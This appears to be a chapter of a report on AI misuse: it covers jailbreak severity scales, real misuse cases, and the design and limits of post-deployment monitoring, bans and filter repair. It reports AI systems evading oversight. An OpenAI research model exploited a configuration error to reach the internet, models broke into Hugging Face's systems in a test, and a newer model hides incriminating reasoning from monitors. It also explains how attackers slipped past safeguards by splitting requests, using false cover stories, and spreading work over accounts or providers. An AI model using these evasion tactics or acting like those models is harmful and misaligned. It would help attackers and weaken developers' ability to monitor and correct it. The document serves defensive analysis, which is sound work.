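The bypass was consistent with the test results, because Anthropic had tested mainly for the worst kind of failure and the government acted on a report of a much smaller one. The two sides disagreed about which failures justify withdrawing a product, and they had no agreed scale for comparing them.

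### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a scale for grading AI jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry body whose member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing*). Ferreira lists the scale's dimensions as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and compares the scale to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software vulnerabilities.

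Anthropic had published a draft with similar dimensions in July, while working on a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and the Forum's final rules may differ from it. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
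- Breadth measures how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little skill and effort someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn or find the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score 0.

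The grader adds the four scores, C, B, W and D, and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"):

initial level = band(C + B + W + D) if C > 0, and 0 if C = 0.

SecurityBrief UK confirms that a total of zero counts as informational and the highest totals count as critical. The grader can then raise the level but can't lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others.

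Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores fits this if each point multiplies the risk, because log(xy) = log x + log y. A small gain that thousands of people can easily use may then be rated as serious as a large gain available to a few. That is reasonable for common crime, but less so if a single attack could do catastrophic damage. The power to raise a level partly remedies this.

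The draft also accounts for answer quality. If a jailbreak produces many wrong answers and only an expert could tell which ones work, its capability gain is lower. Most of the benchmarks described earlier don't adjust for this.

### Where the Fable 5 bypass falls on the scale

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique's capability gain was zero or close to it. If that score is exactly zero, grading stops and the finding is classed as informational, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

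A grader who gave the exploit code one point for capability gain would have to score the other axes too. Breadth might score above zero, since the technique exposed several vulnerabilities. The result would then depend on how much skill the technique required and how easily other people could find it. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore determine whether the rest of the evidence counts.

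Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero.

This is the right way to measure the harm that one additional jailbreak does. But if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model become less severe on the scale, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Each developer could then correctly rate its own jailbreaks as minor while attackers' abilities keep growing. Developers and governments would need to track separately how much help attackers can get from all available models.

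Who grades a jailbreak's severity also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies dispute the severity of the jailbreaks outsiders report, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. A published scale would let outsiders check a company's reasoning, especially if they could run the comparison with other models themselves. If one had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could have argued over a specific capability score, and independent testers could have helped settle the dispute.

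### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic described a real attack in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company believed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few important decisions in each operation.

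The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the operation into small technical requests that looked innocent and telling Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic called this a jailbreak, which is fair because Claude did what its safeguards should have prevented, but the attackers didn't need strange symbols or encoded text. Many of their requests resembled those of an honest security tester. The main difference was that the targets hadn't agreed to the test.

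A model can't verify such an agreement from the conversation alone. Anthropic makes this point in its July 2026 rules, where it says that legitimate and harmful penetration testing differ in who is doing it and with what authority. It chose to block penetration testing on Fable 5 for everyone until it can better limit access to people it trusts. This makes the attackers' cover story much less useful, but honest testers also lose access.

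Claude also made mistakes during the campaign. It sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A benchmark judge might have marked some of those answers as successful attacks, even though they wasted the attackers' effort. The attackers evidently still found the model useful.

### Influence operations

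On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

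The operators probably avoided triggering ChatGPT's refusals rather than overcoming them. Writing an article, or a memo in an official style, is ordinary work for a chatbot. The deception lay in the false name on the article or the claim that someone had leaked the memo, and the operators could leave both out of their prompts. Refusing every such request would also block legitimate work by journalists and civil servants. OpenAI banned the accounts as a further safeguard, but only after some of the material had reached the public. The next section covers how providers detect such accounts.

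Anthropic's severity scale would not apply to these campaigns, because it covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. The campaigns also show that the volume of AI-written text is a poor guide to its effect. The AI-written comments mostly went unnoticed, while the claims that drew official denials came from an operation that had built a fake institution to support them.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

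In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to a November Futurism report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who argues that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that none of the other steps needed AI.

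A company gives an internal tool access to its systems so that the tool can do useful work, and an attacker who gains control of the tool may get that access too. Refusal training offers little protection against this because the attacker's instructions can look like normal business. The most important safeguards are limits on what the tool may do and checks outside the model before a dangerous action, such as those in CaMeL. At Binance, such controls were absent or too weak to stop the attackers from using the tool. Testing the model only in chat would have missed this risk.

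### What attackers want from a model

Testers typically ask a model for something forbidden, but the people in these cases wanted to get into computer networks, convince the public of a false story, or get money. They used AI for some of the steps, many of which would not look harmful to a judge who saw each one separately.

They were also skilled, and a refusal gives less protection against skilled people. Suppose a project has k steps of equal length and a model helps with each one with probability q, with one try per step. A novice who can't do any step alone needs the model's help every time, so they succeed with probability qᵏ. An expert can do the refused steps by hand and still saves, on average, a share q of the labour.

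With q = 0.6 and ten steps, the novice succeeds about 0.6% of the time, while the expert saves 60% of the work. Sharma and colleagues used the novice calculation to justify their focus on universal jailbreaks. If better safeguards halve q to 0.3, the novice's chance falls by a factor of 1,024, but the expert still saves 30% of the work. The same improvement can therefore almost eliminate the threat from novices but only slow experts down.

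State-backed hackers and professional propagandists are more like the expert. They mainly want cheap, fast labour, so they can tolerate a model that refuses some requests and gets others wrong. If it refuses a step, they can use a different model for that step. A test would better measure how much the protected model helps them if it gave skilled people a complete task in a simulated network, with and without the model, and compared how long they took.

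A novice following forbidden instructions is still a real danger, and the usual tests address it more directly. These cases don't show that developers were wrong to test for it. None of them involved biological or chemical weapons, for which developers have built their strictest filters. That could be because the filters work, because few people try, or because nobody has discovered an attempt.

### The limits of case evidence

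A documented case proves that something can happen. The espionage campaign is enough to refute a claim that refusal training reliably stops professional hackers.

Cases don't give a rate, because the number of known cases depends on two unknown quantities:

known cases = number of attacks × share that someone detects and publishes.

If three attacks are known, there may have been only three, or there may have been 300. If the number of reports doubles in a year, attackers may have become more active, or providers may have become better at detecting attacks. Even a complete list of successful attacks would not be enough to calculate a success rate, which also requires the number of failed attacks.

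The missing cases also differ from the known ones. A careful attacker who spreads work over many accounts is less likely to appear in a company's report than a careless one. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. These omissions make misuse look rarer than it is. But published cases also leave out people who gave up after a model refused their request, so they understate what safeguards achieve.

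It is also hard to tell how much difference the AI made. North Korean hackers stole cryptocurrency long before companies had AI tools to hijack, and governments ran false news outlets before chatbots existed. To measure AI's contribution, an investigator would have to estimate what the same people would have done without it. Segal's view of the Binance theft is one such estimate, but an outside expert's judgement is not a controlled comparison.

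Finally, the main sources often have a stake in how an attack is described. Anthropic is the source for the weaker models' results on the Amazon findings, the new filter's 99% block rate and CAISI's favourable opinion, and it had good reason to present the bypass as minor. That doesn't make its account false, and other researchers could repeat the comparison with weaker models if they had the original report. Outsiders usually can't check a company's account of misuse on its own service, because only the company has the logs. Those logs contain far more attempts than companies publish, including many that failed.

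## How monitoring after deployment works

Monitoring after deployment means watching how people use a released system to detect attacks, respond to them and repair the safeguards. A major advantage is that the provider can spot an attacker from failed attacks in its logs before any attempt works.

### From signal to repair

The fastest checks run during the conversation, because they have to stop a harmful answer before the user can read it. OpenAI's safety report on ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks, describes a two-tier check. A fast classifier flags text about biology. A slower reasoning model then checks whether the flagged text gives dangerous help, and the system blocks it if so. The check covers all of the product's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers.

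A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI would choose this monitoring if he could have only one layer of defence, because a jailbroken model usually still writes about the harm it is about to do. But this signal may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

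When a system blocks an answer, the user may be an attacker or a student with an awkward question. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes a system in which a blocked answer triggers an automated review, and people look at the case when needed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software but are slow and hard to scale. Staff can also search stored logs for attacks that the live checks missed. If they learn of a new jailbreak in June, they can look for people who used it in May. The logs also contain many innocent users' private conversations, which is a reason not to keep everything.

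Some attacks are visible only across several conversations. An attacker can divide a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps, as the spies who used Claude Code did, or spread it over several accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for high-risk users, the company has given its monitors more context to help them catch this kind of hacking. Astra also refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. An attacker who raises suspicion may therefore face stricter safeguards on the next attempt.

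Investigators can find connections that no filter could detect from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts. The investigation led to a website full of copied academic work and an index that praised Russia's "sovereignty", all promoting a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI banned the whole cluster of ChatGPT accounts behind the campaign.

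Providers also depend on outside reports, since a monitor may not recognise a new kind of attack. OpenAI watches social media for jailbreaks and pays selected researchers who find universal jailbreaks in biology. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for people who find jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking.

Providers usually respond to suspected attacks in stages. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, explains that a company whose traffic repeatedly looks high-risk gets error messages and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access to the model. Some delay is reasonable because the company may have thousands of customers and only one attacker. If the company sends OpenAI a coded identifier for each customer, OpenAI can block the attacker alone. Providers can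 also act before an attack succeeds. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access.

A ban removes one attacker, but others can still exploit the same weakness. To repair it, OpenAI's staff first check that they can reproduce the jailbreak and that the monitors missed it. They then correct the automated filters, update the safety tests and decide whether the model needs retraining. The company also keeps old jailbreaks and tries them on new models. A static test like this works well for finding out whether an old weakness has returned.

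### Repeated failure as a signal

An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts to break a model leaves traces that a monitoring team can compare with ordinary use to pick out the attacker. This comparison isn't possible in a test before release, because everyone taking part has permission to attack the model and there are no ordinary users.

The comparison can distinguish attackers from ordinary users even if the monitor is weak. Suppose it flags 2% of an attacker's attempts and 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A single attempt is then only 20 times as likely to raise an alarm as an ordinary conversation. But after 100 conversations each, about 32% of attackers would have raised at least three alarms, compared with about 0.015% of ordinary users, which makes attackers more than 2,000 times as likely to reach that count.

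This calculation assumes that alarms are independent, which is often false for honest users. A virologist might trigger a biology filter every day. Providers therefore need a way to recognise legitimate specialists, and OpenAI offers vetted life scientists a less restricted service. The signal is also weaker against someone who develops a jailbreak on an open model and needs only a few attempts on the live product.

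OpenAI tested its monitoring process by sending two days of red-teamers' traffic through it. Every red-teamer active in that period ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that the process can handle persistent attackers, but the test doesn't show how well the process finds a few attackers among millions of other users.

### What a ban does to the odds

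Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the provider detects it with probability d whether or not it succeeds. The provider closes the account after the first attempt it detects. If that attempt succeeded, it still counts as a success because the attacker keeps the answer.

Let P be the chance of at least one success before the account closes. The first attempt may succeed. If it fails without detection, the attacker is back at the starting point, with the same chance P. So

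P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P,

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + d − pd).

With p = 0.1% and d = 2%, P is about 4.8%. With no risk of detection, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts and would eventually succeed. This monitor misses 49 out of 50 attempts, yet it gives strong protection because each attempt is 20 times as likely to be detected as to succeed.

But the attacker may open another account. With m accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ. The table shows this chance for p = 0.1%.

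| Accounts the attacker can open | 2% of attempts detected | 10% detected | 50% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 39% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 91% | 39% | 9.5% |

The weakest monitor loses most of its protective effect when an attacker has 50 fresh accounts. When p and d are small, the result depends mainly on m × p / d. A provider could therefore reduce the attacker's chance of success from 91% to about 22% by making attempts ten times less likely to succeed, detecting ten times as many of them, or limiting the attacker to five accounts.

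Identity checks can make bans a more serious obstacle by making closed accounts harder to replace. In the example, an attacker needs 21 accounts on average to get one success, which means replacing a closed account 20 times. If a new account takes five minutes and an email address, the replacements take less than two hours in total. If each one requires a convincing new identity that takes ten hours to arrange, they take 200 hours.

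OpenAI tells companies that its blocks on individual customers work only if blocked people can't open a new account. But its identifiers are optional, and a company that doesn't check who its customers are may give the same person a new identifier for each new account. Gleave considers account bans weak for now, citing Anthropic's attempt to block accounts based in China as an example. Stricter checks would help, but they reduce every honest user's privacy, and an attacker can still take over someone else's account.

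The assumption of independence also fails for real attackers. A well-disguised request may be both more likely to succeed and harder to detect. Attackers can use what they learn on one account on the next, so p can rise. But if staff notice the same unusual pattern on several accounts, they can close them all at once, in which case 50 accounts give the attacker far fewer than 50 separate chances.

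Bans also affect people who already have a working jailbreak, if they need to use it many times. Suppose a project requires 100 harmful answers and the monitor detects 2% of these exchanges. The chance of getting them all undetected on one account is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, while someone who needs only one answer has a 98% chance.

### Rare attackers among millions of users

Monitoring has a problem that a test of deliberately harmful prompts can hide, which is that almost all real use is harmless. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. The monitor detects 90% of the malicious conversations and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others. It then produces

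- 90 true alerts (90% of 100), and
- about 10,000 false alerts (0.1% of 9,999,900).

Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 alerts are real. If the provider banned everyone the monitor flagged, it would ban about 111 innocent people for every attacker. At ten minutes per alert, staff would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all.

Providers deal with this by reviewing alerts in stages. Suppose a slower, more careful model examines the 10,090 alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones but only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones for a person to read, which takes about 30 hours. Nearly half of these alerts are true, but the provider now misses 19 malicious conversations instead of 10.

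ChatGPT agent's monitor uses a fast classifier to find biology-related content and a reasoning model to identify dangerous content. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and about 74% of what it flagged was about biology. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. If both detection rates held for real attacks and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80% of those attacks. The 65% figure depends on how much of the test set was dangerous, so it could be much lower in real traffic, where dangerous content is far rarer, even if the monitor worked equally well.

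An extra stage helps most when it has information the earlier one lacked, such as the whole conversation or the account's history. Otherwise, the two stages are likely to miss the same attacks. Gleave is similarly concerned that probes can make several defences depend on the same internal signals.

A better classifier can also reduce reviewers' work without missing more abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes a tool that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse so that human reviewers can decide what to do. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones.

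The more harm a mistaken penalty would do, the more stages should come before it. Briefly delaying an answer does little harm to an innocent user, so one alarm may be enough. A permanent ban or a report to the police needs much stronger evidence. ChatGPT's new penalties for people who seek sexual material involving children follow this pattern, according to Technopolis News. Users first get a warning and a 24-hour suspension, and repeat offenders may lose their accounts permanently.

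### The exposure window

Once someone has found a working jailbreak, the damage depends on how long it keeps working. The exposure window is

exposure window = time to detect + time to repair.

If attackers try the jailbreak λ times a day and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of harmful answers is λ × p × (exposure window in days).

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day with a 1% success rate, and the provider takes 20 days to notice the weakness and 10 days to repair it. The attackers get about 300 harmful answers. Lowering the success rate to 0.9% through better training would reduce that to 270, while cutting the repair time to 2 days would reduce it to 220. At a steady rate of use, the proportionally larger change prevents more harmful answers, and a provider can often shorten a slow repair by more than it can improve an already strong filter.

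Speed matters more when the jailbreak is spreading. If its use doubles every five days, most of the harmful answers come near the end of the window, so shortening the window from 30 days to 22 prevents about 68% of them. Lowering the success rate from 1% to 0.9% still prevents only 10%.

Detecting a failure may take longer than fixing it. If a team can update a filter overnight but takes three weeks to learn that the filter has failed, it gains little from making updates faster. This is a good reason to pay for outside reports and search social media. OpenAI now runs a rapid-response programme around the clock.

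Bans also work less well when they are delayed. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 4.8% chance of success on one account. If staff take a day to act on an alert and the attacker's program makes 200 more attempts in the meantime, the chance rises to about 22%.

A lower attack success rate is more valuable when a single answer does most of the damage. If an attacker gets a password or a working piece of malicious code, closing the account an hour later won't take it back. Fast repair also can't help if nobody detects the attack. Fast repair helps most when the harm requires long use of the model. OpenAI judges that an attacker would have to keep probing and using the model for weeks or months to cause severe harm with biological weapons.

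### A safety case for misuse

A provider still needs to decide whether its tests, bans and repairs are enough together. It can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

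The developer starts by measuring how much effort it takes to get harmful answers from the model. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests answered against time spent. A partial answer counts for less than an answer as helpful as the unprotected model would give.

The developer tests bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The team can't try illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity, so experts estimate how long those would take.

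The test also has to account for repairs the developer could make during a real attack. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every answer in one afternoon, but a novice might benefit from only a few answers a day, which would give the developer time to retrain its filters overnight. In the test, the filters are therefore retrained after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

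To turn all this into risk, Clymer and colleagues use

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause harm each year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards don't change a novice's eventual chance of success in this model, but they make it take longer to reach:

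p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Q is the number of requests a novice would make per week with an unprotected model, so r requests would take r/Q weeks. E(r) is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards, including time lost to bans.

As a made-up example, suppose 20 novices a year start a project, and those who finish have a 5% chance of causing harm. Without AI the project takes 30 weeks, and with an unprotected model it takes 10. Getting past the safeguards adds 9 weeks of jailbreaking and 6 weeks of replacing closed accounts.

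| Situation | Weeks needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 30 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Unprotected model | 10 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Safeguards without bans | 19 | 16% | 0.16 |
| Safeguards with bans | 25 | 8% | 0.08 |

The risk the model adds is the number of successes a year beyond those that would happen without AI. It falls from 0.34 without safeguards to 0.10 with safeguards but no bans, and to 0.02 with both. In this example, people give up because the extra time is more than they are willing to spend.

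The last part is response time. The developer simulates novices who start at random times, then supposes that someone releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards suddenly stop working. In an illustration by Clymer and colleagues, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because novices still need time to finish their projects. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem, or restrict access to the model, within one month of identifying the rising risk. That leaves up to two months to notice it. The one-month period is arbitrary, and the three months come from example values, so neither is a recommendation for a real product.

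### The assumptions that matter most

The argument depends on novices being the only people the model could help enough to push risk above the limit. Extra weeks of jailbreaking would deter skilled attackers much less, because they can do the steps the model refuses to help with themselves. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent includes experts as well as novices, so a developer with that threat model would need a second argument to cover experts.

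The red team must also be at least as good at getting past the safeguards as the novices it represents. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with proven skill, paying them for success and giving them no stake in the product's release. They also let red-teamers choose the easiest requests first, which a novice with a real project couldn't do. These choices make the estimate more cautious. But novices can use a jailbreak that someone much more skilled has published, so the developer has to keep testing after release and let its red team look for such jailbreaks, including on black markets.

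A weaker assumption in the simulation is that a public jailbreak doesn't change how often people try to cause harm. Some people would probably start trying because they had heard that the safeguards no longer worked. If twice as many people started, the risk would grow faster and could pass the limit in less than three months. A developer can allow for this by simulating a sudden increase in attempts, but it would have to guess the size of the increase.

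The case also requires that causing harm take longer than responding. With a one-month deadline for responding, a novice who needed only a few days would finish first. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem, so their approach fits a long biological project better than an attack that needs only a few answers.

Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such projects or how long they persist. The researchers describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. In the made-up example, if 16% of novices rather than 8% were willing to spend 25 weeks, the protected model's estimated contribution would rise fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10 successes a year, even with the same safeguards.

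## What the record of monitoring shows

The safety case for misuse assumes that a developer can fix its filters before many people exploit a new jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested part of that assumption by measuring how many examples of an attack a developer needs to block similar ones.

### Repairing a filter from one example

The experiment covered six families of jailbreak, including requests in code, conversations that escalate gradually, and prompts that an attacking model keeps refining. For each family, the defender received one or a few prompts that had worked. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per family, applying the same method to other harmful requests. The best of five repair methods was to train an input filter on the real examples, the imitations and some harmless prompts. The researchers tested this filter in front of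 three models, including GPT-4o.

With one example from each attack family, the defender cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants it had not seen, such as a different code. A 15-fold cut would reduce a variant's success rate from 60% to 4%.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Adding the full set to the real examples cut the average success rate across familiar and unfamiliar attacks from about 12% to about 1.3%. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on familiar attacks but generalised less well to the variants.

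The repair hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, but the test was easy. The requests came from a version of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations without inappropriate content. That version probably contained few of the questions about viruses or software flaws that a repaired filter is most likely to block by mistake. Peng and colleagues also suspect that training the filter on prompts from the same collection partly explains why refusals rose so little.

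The experiment also left out two of the hardest parts of a real repair. The researchers assumed that someone had already spotted the successful jailbreaks, though spotting them may take longer than retraining the filter. They also chose the unfamiliar variants in advance, so nobody studied the repaired filter to look for a way around it. They warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks to exploit it.

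Repairs to commercial systems have had more mixed results. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The filters in the 2024 experiment blocked familiar attacks at about the same rate. When Anthropic redesigned its weapons filters and let bounty participants attack the new versions, high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt fell by a little more than half. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but a repair may well help much less when attackers can respond to it.

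A developer can also look for weaknesses before attackers find them. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all of its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system, which the company compared with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. In October, Anthropic declared the goal met. If that's right, the company no longer has to wait for outsiders to find many of these jailbreaks. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covers only biological weapons.

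### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors most internal and external uses of its models. An unknown share is therefore unmonitored, and attackers would benefit from knowing which uses those are. Before a public release, OpenAI examines alerts from employ ​ees' use and has outsiders test the protections against misuse.

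The same account describes a clear case of detection, in which monitors noticed that one of OpenAI's own research models had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. But a research model is easier to monitor than a hostile customer, because the company knows what task it gave the model and can stop the work without cutting off any users.

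Much of what OpenAI has published about its monitors concerns this internal problem. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, from probes of a model's internal activity to a response by people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has red-teamers attack it, and audits internal traffic. The same methods would suit monitors for misuse by customers. Simulated attacks show what a monitor misses, and audits of real traffic can uncover problems that nobody thought to simulate.

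Anthropic is also working on monitors that read a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says these are becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic still has to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors, so it is too early to treat them as a finished safeguard. Lindsey is mainly concerned with models that misbehave on their own, and a monitor built to catch them might not recognise a model that is obediently helping a criminal.

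### Detection rates, false alarms and response times

Developers have published some figures on monitoring and repair, but most are test results or targets. The table combines figures from earlier sections with two newer ones.

| Published figure | What it applies to | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor catches about 84% of dangerous biology content | ChatGPT agent | Deliberately hard test set |
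| Every active red-teamer reaches human review | OpenAI's enforcement process | Two-day exercise |
| Classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with one technique | Claude Fable 5 | Test of a known attack |
| Alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity | Behaviour of OpenAI's models | Design target |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt | OpenAI's research models | Stated capability |

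Maundrill (2026) reported the 30-minute target in August, in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after an internal test in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 35 seconds start with the order to halt, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem. Neither figure measures how quickly OpenAI catches a person misusing ChatGPT.

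The most important missing number is the share of real attacks that monitors detect. A provider can't measure it directly, since it doesn't know how many attacks it missed. It could estimate the share by comparing two sources of information. Suppose its monitors identify 60 attackers in a month, while outside reports independently identify 20, of whom the monitors had also caught 12. The monitors then caught 12 of the 20 attackers in the outside sample, or 60%, which suggests a total of about

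60 × 20 / 12 = 100 attackers.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. With only 20 people in the outside sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 36% to 81%. The estimate is also too high if careful attackers avoid both the monitors and the outside reports. Still, the public would learn more from it than from a detection rate measured on a test set.

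False alarms in live traffic are easier to measure. A provider can have trained reviewers check a random sample of alerts and publish the share that were mistaken. The table doesn't include that share for ordinary users.

Ban counts are even harder to interpret. One attacker who opens 50 accounts can add 50 to the total, and the total leaves out professionals who never trigger an alert. A provider would need to report how many people it thinks were behind the accounts, how long the accounts had been active, and how many bans it reversed on appeal.

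More disclosure wouldn't settle every question, because monitoring methods are still new. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

### Where monitoring fails

A developer can't monitor or repair the copies of an open model that people run on their own computers. But many people use open models through a hosting company, which could monitor that use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosts, companies that offer AI products and users to secure the systems they each control. This would cover hosted models, but someone with enough computing power can run a model without a host. OpenAI competes with developers of open models,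 so it has a commercial interest in such rules as well as a safety argument for them.

Some customers arrange for a provider not to store their prompts or answers, and a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to do so. The provider can still run checks during a conversation, but its staff can't search past conversations for a jailbreak they have just learned about. They also can't compare this week's requests with last month's, so slow attacks are harder to detect. The provider then depends on the customer to keep records and find out which of the customer's users was responsible for an attack.

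Other attackers divide a task so that no single account looks suspicious. Suppose a project needs 12 questionable requests, and a provider reviews any account that makes five. An attacker who spreads the requests evenly over three accounts makes only four from each and avoids review. The provider can still catch this attacker if it links the accounts through payment details or similar prompts. If the attacker spreads the requests evenly over three companies instead, each company sees only a third of the project. To detect the attacker, the companies would have to share information about suspicious users, which raises privacy problems and could spread one company's mistake about an innocent person to the others.

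Services that resell access to a model create a similar problem, because they can mix many people's requests under one customer account. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reports that from 20 November 2026, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval. An app that uses a model only for its own features doesn't need this approval, though OpenAI's other rules still apply. The rule gives OpenAI a chance to ask who a reseller's users are, but an attacker could still use an ordinary app that accepts free-form questions.

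Monitoring should work better against people who need many answers than against those who need only one, because each request is another chance to notice a pattern. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, usually takes a great many requests. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Security* page that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign.

Peng and colleagues suggest that monitoring might help even with quick attacks, because people who find a jailbreak may first try it on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous. If monitors notice these trials, the provider can repair the filter before a dangerous request arrives. This works best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use the same methods as attackers. A professional group could practice on an open model instead, where no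 monitor would see it.

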